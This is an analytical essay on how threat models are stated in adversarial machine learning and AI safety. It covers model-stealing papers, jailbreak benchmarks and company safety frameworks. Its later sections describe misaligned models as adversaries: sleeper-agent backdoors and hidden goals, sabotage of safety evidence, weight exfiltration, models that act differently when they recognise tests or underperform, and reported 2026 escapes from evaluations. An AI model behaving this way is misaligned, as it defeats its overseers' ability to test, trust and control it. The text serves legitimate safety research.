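An attacker who wants a working classifier for free needs the copy to be accurate, while one who wants to practise attacks on it needs fidelity, because the copy should make the same mistakes as the target. Neither measure determines the other. If the target is right on 80% of images and the copy on 90%, fidelity, the share of images on which they agree, can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. No measure appears in all 47 papers, so readers often cannot compare two attacks even when both assume the same attacker knowledge.

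Some papers report a third measure, which is how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target. Oliynyk and colleagues looked at 12 of these papers and found perturbation bounds from 0.01 to 0.9. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the larger bounds would let an attacker turn every image grey, so those scores are a poor measure of how good the copy is.

Even an explicit description can omit or obscure important details. Of the 47 papers, 29 do not mention whether the attacker trained the copy from scratch or started from an existing model, although starting from an existing model can be a considerable advantage. The term "data-free" is also ambiguous. Some researchers mean that the attacker never uses a real image, while others allow the attacker to train an image generator on real photographs, as long as the copy is trained only on the generator's output.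 Oliynyk and colleagues had to group both kinds of attack together because attackers who avoid real photographs often use a generator that someone else trained on them.

According to Oliynyk and colleagues, research on evasion has established threat models, unlike research on model stealing. Guidelines for testing defences are based on these threat models, so researchers can match attacks with defences and compare attacks that follow the same rules. The contrast with model stealing is fair but limited, since about half of the 88 papers in which Apruzzese and colleagues found inconsistent definitions were about evasion. Still, evasion researchers have a few standard settings that an author can state in one line, such as full knowledge of the model and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, while research on model stealing has no equivalent.

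A standard setting would also make unrealistic assumptions easier to spot. For example, attacks that use no real images usually need millions of queries, and few of the companies in the practitioner survey by Grosse and colleagues would allow that many.

### Answering the question without describing an attacker

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for authors, and one item is "State a precise threat model". Suppose an author responds, "We evaluate our defence against strong, state-of-the-art attacks." This answer describes tests but does not specify what the attacker wants, knows or may change. Anyone who checks only that every item has an answer would miss the omission.

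That answer is invented, but a published list of questions allows a similar one. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) offer the list to people who plan red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws in a system. One question is what the threat model is, and the follow-up questions are whether the exercise should illustrate a handful of weaknesses, look for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one, such as divulging a recipe for explosives.

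A team could fully answer the question by writing "We are assessing whether the model divulges a recipe for explosives", but a reader still would not know whether the attacker is a curious teenager or a trained chemist, or whether he can send one message or ten thousand. A later question is whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's, so a team that works through the whole list will have to think about the attacker. These examples show that authors can state a threat model as a formality, but not how many do.

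### Language model papers

The wording of that question follows from Feffer and colleagues' definition of a threat model as the risk or risks for which testers evaluate a model. This roughly matches the attacker's goal in security researchers' three-part definition. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and sorted them by the threat model "implied or specified in each". Their totals combine implied and specified threat models, so they don't show how many papers stated one.

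Feffer and colleagues counted papers by the kind of harm they looked for. Sixty-nine looked for outputs whose harmfulness people may dispute, such as hate speech or answers to questions about bombs. Another 19 looked for outputs that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as private information or leaked training data. Fourteen papers covered both kinds and two covered neither. Some people would put bomb-making instructions in the second group, but the figures would still describe goals.

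Feffer and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on what to assume about the attacker's capabilities, though they did not count these assumptions. Many papers assume that the attacker can only send prompts. Others assume that the attacker can poison the training data, or has enough computing power to search for strings that defeat the model's safety training. In one paper, the attacker can run the model both with and without its safety training and use the difference between the two. A defence that stops an attacker who can only send prompts may do nothing against this one. Feffer and colleagues suggest that researchers should be asked in future guidelines to emphasise and defend their assumptions about the attacker.

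They also examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, and found similar differences in budget. Members of the public recruited as testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while reports of two exercises mention red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Most of the exercises had broad goals, such as finding any "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore many risks. But some testers with little time kept returning to one risk area where harmful outputs were easy to get. A broad goal can therefore narrow what gets tested, because testers choose an easier goal.

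Some companies have since made their red-teaming more systematic. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents the standard set of categories that Microsoft's red team uses to describe threats and guide its work. This is one company's account of its own practice, so it does not show what is usual elsewhere.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. About half concern the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding bugs in code. The review checked for nine mistakes, but a missing threat model was not one of them. Every paper contained at least one of the nine, and their authors had discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

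Three of the researchers, including Arp, had worked on the earlier review of 30 papers, which had a category for threat models. They left that category out of the new list because they were looking for problems specific to language models or that language models make much worse. The omission therefore does not mean that the threat models in these papers are sound.

One of the nine mistakes, closely related to the category in the earlier review, is training a model on data from the internet without checking whether somebody has poisoned it by tampering with it. Evertz and colleagues found this mistake in 3 papers and considered it likely in 17 more, and none of the 20 mentions the risk.

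The most common mistake was failing to identify the model precisely, which affected 53 papers throughout and another 9 in part. None of them discusses the problem. A precise description of the attacker is much less useful if readers don't know exactly which model was attacked. Evertz and colleagues showed that the version matters by giving models a secret to keep and making 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the secret in 4.6% of attempts and a later version in 16.1%, so a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

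The differences were larger for an open model. Many people run such models in compressed form, with each parameter rounded to save memory. Evertz and colleagues tested two versions of CodeLlama 7B from different sources, both of which store each parameter in four bits. The attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time on one and 58.2% on the other, compared with 18.2% and 19.4% without compression.

Neither Feffer and colleagues nor Evertz and colleagues counted how many papers on language model safety state a threat model, so neither review shows whether most of them do.

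### What leaderboards ask for

A leaderboard can set a common threat model even when authors have not agreed on one. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness to adversarial examples. Its contributors do not have to describe an attacker because the benchmark specifies one, who knows the model completely and may change each image within a fixed norm limit.

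Croce and colleagues ask contributors for a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which need not be public. They then test every model with the same four attacks, run one after another. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. The four attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and it fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted one of them 30 times from different points. These results refute the original claim because the new tests used the same threat model.

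Two earlier projects had each lacked either the common rules or the tests. DEEPSEC tried many combinations of attack and defence, but some of its tests used threat models that the defences had not been trained for. RobustML collected designers' claims about their defences and relied on outsiders to test them, but outsiders did not do so often enough.

RobustBench gets reliable results partly by excluding defences that its standard attacks cannot test properly. It does not accept models that give the attacker no useful gradient, use randomness, or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. The first rule would exclude thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Croce and colleagues chose reliability over wider coverage, but they say they will relax the rules if better attacks become available.

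The benchmark also uses "threat model" in a narrow sense. In its software, a user selects a threat model by typing the name of a norm. By 2021 the leaderboards had 83 entries for the limit on each colour value, 18 for the Euclidean limit, and 26 for "common corruptions", which imitate natural changes to images. Measuring robustness to these corruptions is useful, but Croce and colleagues list them under "threat model" even though, as they explain, nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

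Several of the people behind RobustBench later helped build a similar project for language models, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). It sets some parts of the threat model for everyone and records others for each attack.

| Part of the threat model | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A reply that a judge counts as fulfilling one of 100 harmful requests |
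| Knowledge of the model | Complete | Recorded for each attack |
| Knowledge of the defence | Complete | No column for it |
| Permitted inputs | Changes within a norm limit | Text of any length |
| Budget | No limit stated | Average number of queries, recorded but not limited |

Setting the goal centrally avoids much of the confusion over success rates. Chao and colleagues recommend using a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, which agreed with the majority vote of three experts on 90.7% of 300 exchanges. Checking responses for refusal phrases agreed with the experts' vote on only 56%, probably in part because 100 of the exchanges were harmless and gave a model no reason to refuse.

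The leaderboard's "Threat model" column lists only the attacker's access to the model. This reveals little, as four attacks on a Llama 2 7B model protected by a perplexity filter show.

| Attack | Entry under "Threat model" | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, a ready-made prompt from a website | Black-box access | Not given |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request | Black-box access | 2,205 |
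| Random search for text to add | Log-probability access | 25 |
| GCG, a gradient search | White-box access | 12.8 million |

Someone who pastes in a prompt from a website has the same entry as someone who runs a second language model and sends thousands of queries. The query column helps to distinguish them, but its figures also need interpretation. According to a note on GCG, the attack used 256,000 queries, one fiftieth of the average in the table. Presumably the average is the total number of queries, including those used in failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. According to a note on the random search, the attacker reused text from earlier attacks on the same model, and it is unclear whether the figure of 25 includes the queries used to find that text.

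The column also does not record whether the attacker knew about the filter. Two attackers with white-box access would have the same entry under "Threat model" even if one had studied the filter and the other had never heard of it. Chao and colleagues do call for adaptive attacks, and deliberately left the attacks unstandardised so that people could tailor them to each defence.

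## Threat models in company safety frameworks and alignment research

In much writing on AI safety, a threat model is a causal story of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. Feffer and colleagues define the term similarly, as the risk for which testers evaluate a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks, defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats".

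Such a story doesn't have to include an attacker. Suppose a power company lets a language model approve changes to its control software. The model is right so often that the engineers stop checking its decisions, and one day it approves a faulty change that blacks out a city. The company could interrupt this sequence at several points, for instance by making the engineers check a random sample of decisions, but there is no attacker whose goal, knowledge and capabilities a researcher could describe. If a saboteur who knew that nobody was checking had submitted the faulty change, that step would contain a threat model in the security sense.

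The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses the term "systemic risk modelling" for a structured way of specifying the pathways by which a risk from a model might materialise. According to its glossary, this is often called threat modelling, but the Code avoids that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

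Causal stories also need the likelihoods that a researcher's threat model leaves out, and the Code asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate might be

$$\text{expected extra harm per year} = N \times b \times u \times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who would try, $b$ is the share of them who get past the safeguards, $u$ is how much the model's help raises their chance of succeeding, and $H$ is the harm if they do. Suppose a hundred people a year would try, half of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help adds 0.2 percentage points to each one's chance of success. That makes one extra attack every ten years. A filter that only 5% of them can beat would reduce this to one a century, but a new model whose help is worth ten times as much would bring it back to one a decade. An attack success rate, however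 carefully somebody measures it, is evidence about $b$ alone.

NIST takes a similar view in draft guidance on misuse, in which the risk depends on the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors as well as on the model, and these factors affect one another. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, introduces the institute's example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and uses that to estimate how many people the safeguards would deter.

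### Naming the misuser

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the institute's five-step advice on testing safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. For the first step, the institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for the system. For example, the rule "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to do so.

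Taken literally, that requirement fails as soon as one user succeeds. The institute calls it "valuable" for the developer to add which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes, but this should not be optional. The institute also lets the developer choose the attacker.

To guard against model theft, the EU code requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to withstand. These must include outside groups without government backing, which the glossary defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. The definition is specific enough that a penetration tester could hire such a team to test a developer's security.

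The code is much vaguer about people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. It calls for safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples, but these are methods that both a teenager and an intelligence agency can use. An appendix on testing, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, fills part of the gap. Testers must at least match the relevant misusers' ability to draw out what the model can do. But the developer defines those misusers in its own risk scenarios, and the code requires only that the scenarios be "appropriate" in number and detail.

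The code includes a requirement similar to Carlini and colleagues' demand for falsifiable claims. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to find out which attack would refute the developer's claim.

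Anthropic's policy describes potential misusers in more detail. Two of its capability thresholds for stronger protections concern chemical and biological weapons. At the lower threshold, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon. At the higher threshold, a model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Another footnote specifies harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

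OpenAI also maintains a threat model for each area of risk and uses it to set measurable thresholds, according to its *Preparedness Framework*. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies the misuser, a novice with a basic technical background, but the highest threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify one. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general aim. Perhaps the user's skill hardly matters with a model this capable, but a safeguard still has to stop somebody, and the threshold alone doesn't indicate whether that is a lone criminal or a government.

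| Document | Actor | Skill and resources | Route | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, misuse | Recommended, but the developer chooses | The developer's assumptions | Use of the deployed system | From the developer's own rules |
| EU code, theft | Outside groups, insiders and others | For outside groups: ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | Attack on the company | Risks from a stolen or leaked model |
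| EU code, misuse | From the developer's own scenarios | Testers must match the actors in them | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning, as examples | Large-scale harm, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups | Basic technical background | Use of its products, or stolen parameters | Potentially catastrophic |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Use of its products, or stolen parameters | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
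| OpenAI, highest cyber threshold | Not named | None needed beyond stating an aim | The model attacks well-defended systems | Not specified in the threshold |

Google DeepMind introduced similar thresholds in 2024. It identified how a model might cause severe harm, then determined the minimum capability the model would need to contribute to that harm. Many developers publish less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' practices, credited an earlier version of Anthropic's policy with mapping actors, attack pathways and harms, but found no public safety framework for some other companies.

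A company can also change the attacker in its threat model without changing its defences. Anthropic's public policy history (2026) records such a change in May 2025. Until then, the company's standard for protecting its more dangerous models against theft had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a sophisticated engineer who copied a model's parameters to sell them. Anthropic called the revision minor. Readers who disagree can see exactly what it gave up, because both versions named the attackers they excluded.

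*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the current version of the framework, asks OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not. The post cites Anthropic's policy as the inspiration for this request.

Describing a misuser well doesn't make a company's whole claim testable. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can test that directly by experiment, but a developer can test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether novices plan better with the model than without it, or by trying to jailbreak the safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards should be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". By that standard, the hundreds of harmful replies that testers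 got from Claude Fable 5 would not in themselves count as a failure, but a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons probably would.

### The model as the adversary

Misalignment is the other main source of harm in these stories. A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend, so the suspected adversary is the model itself. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, surveys published accounts of how this could end in catastrophe and sorts them by technical cause and by the path from the cause to the disaster. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, and the model learns it. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right behaviour, but the model learns a different goal that happened to fit the training examples. In many of the accounts, a capable model then seeks power because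 power is useful for almost any goal, and so becomes an adversary that nobody intended to build.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, brings the two meanings of "threat model" together by classifying harms according to who the adversary is, if there is one. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. Two other classes of harm have no adversary: mistakes, in which the system does not know that it is causing harm, and structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and systems. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, for which security researchers have methods, at least in principle. The blackout at the power company would be a mistake, so it belongs to neither class.

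Official documents also treat AI models as possible threats. In the EU code's glossary, the insiders who might attack a company include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the company's own AI models, which might copy their parameters out of secure storage. The code requires every developer to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four.

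Anthropic's policy contains the most detailed story of this kind. The actor is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. It needs only a moderate ability to work towards a goal by itself and to conceal what it is doing. It would probably be working inside an AI company, where it could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The harm is sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This story covers every column of the table above, in more detail than OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks does.

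Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic breached real outside systems during evaluations in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. This suggests that the test's designers had not treated the model as a possible attacker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training.

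### What developers can know about such an attacker

A misaligned model's capabilities are the easiest part of a threat model to state. The developer decides which files the model can open, which tools it can use, and whether it can reach the internet. The developer can also limit the model's running time and spending. These limits hold only if the software that enforces them works. The model's skill is less certain, but testers can measure it by giving the model difficult tasks.

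The model's knowledge is harder to describe. A developer can search the training data for papers about a safeguard and read the model's whole prompt, but can't easily tell what the model has inferred from them. The most important inference is whether it is being tested. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests assuming that the model can tell when it is being tested and knows how the safeguards work.

A model's goal is mostly a guess. Every spam message is evidence of what the spammer wants. A model's behaviour is also evidence of its goal, but a model whose goal is to be helpful and one whose goal is only to appear helpful until it has more power may behave identically for a long time. Anthropic's scenario therefore concerns whether a system could carry out sabotage if something directed it towards that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently", which does not require establishing that the system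 has the goal.

Researchers can also plant the goal themselves. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an influential study led by Anthropic, stated two threat models. In one, somebody plants a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training. In the other, called deceptive instrumental alignment, a model acquires a hidden goal during training and behaves well so that the developer will deploy it. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour made some models better at recognising the real trigger.

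The experiment is direct evidence for the poisoning threat model, since a human attacker could plant such a behaviour and the results refuted the claim that standard safety training would remove it. The evidence is conditional for the other threat model, in which a model acquires a hidden goal on its own. Safety training might fail to remove such a goal, but the experiment did not show how often models acquire one. A goal that arises on its own might also be easier or harder to remove than one that researchers planted.

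Different claims about a misaligned model therefore need different experiments, and one kind of claim has none.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | What remains open if the claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot send data out of the test network, even if it tries | A copy with orders to try gets data out | A more determined attempt might succeed |
| Safety training removes hidden goals | Researchers plant a goal and it survives the training | Other goals might respond differently |
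| In ordinary use, the model sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000 | Testers find sabotage at a clearly higher rate | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| The model may have a hostile goal that no test can reveal | None | Everything |

A little arithmetic shows how much the third claim depends on what the model knows. Suppose that a model sabotages a share $r$ of its tasks when it takes them for real work, that it never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $q$ of tests. If testers run $n$ independent tests and find no sabotage, they can be about 95% confident that

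$$r < \frac{3}{n(1-q)}.$$

If the model recognises none of 10,000 tests as tests, $r$ is below 0.03%. This upper limit rises to 0.3% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 30% if it recognises 99.9%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no upper limit on $r$. Running more tests helps only if the model mistakes some of them for real work, and the testers may not know how often it does.

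### Should developers assume the worst?

The case for treating the model as a worst-case attacker is that a developer does not need to know the model's goal if they can show that it could not do serious damage even if it tried. Similarly, a security claim in cryptography can cover every attacker within certain limits, so nobody has to guess what a particular attacker will do. Developers can test their claim by having a copy of the model try its best to do such damage, much as a bank pays people to break into its own systems.

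Precaution supports the same conclusion. The EU code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data is missing or too poor for a complete assessment. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once models do much of the research behind their own safety assessments, because those models might have manipulated much of the key evidence. A company that waits to observe a hostile goal may also get its first clear evidence from the harm it hoped to prevent.

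This approach works best while models are weak. Anthropic expects the argument that its models will not commit sabotage to rely heavily on limits to their capabilities at first, and later on evidence about their tendencies and on monitoring and restrictions. That shift had begun by February 2026, when the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

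The opposing view is that claims about an attacker are hard to test when researchers infer the attacker rather than observe it. If a model misbehaves in a test, that counts as evidence of a hostile goal, and if it behaves well, it may be hiding one, so on this reasoning no test can show that the model is safe. With human misusers, a company can at least study police records, banned accounts and past attacks to learn what they want and can do. There is no such record of a model's goal, so researchers can assume the attacker is as cunning as they need it to be for their argument. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers applies equally to a model that nobody has caught pursuing a hidden goal.

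The 2026 incidents answer only part of this objection. They are good evidence that models can break out of a test and attack real systems, a capability that previously had to be inferred. But Axios describes models that plan and conduct attacks "in pursuit of broader goals", especially when the developer has lowered their safeguards. A model that was told to hack something and hacked the wrong thing fits that description even if it has no hidden hostility. Whether the model was hostile hardly matters to the person whose system it broke into, but it matters a great deal for research, because a model that is too eager to finish its task would need different training and tests from one that hides its hostility until it has a chance to act.

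Worst-case assumptions also have a drawback, since a company that trusts its models with nothing gets little use from them. Deciding how much access is worth the risk requires an estimate of how likely a model is to have the bad goal, and assuming that the goal exists does not provide one.

Developers could avoid much of this dispute by making claims about what a model can do with the access it has, and reporting evidence about its goals separately. An experiment can disprove a claim about access whatever the model's goals are. The experiment can still miss capabilities, because a copy of the model told to break out might not try its hardest. Its result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as with any other attack. The EU code requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them by underperforming.
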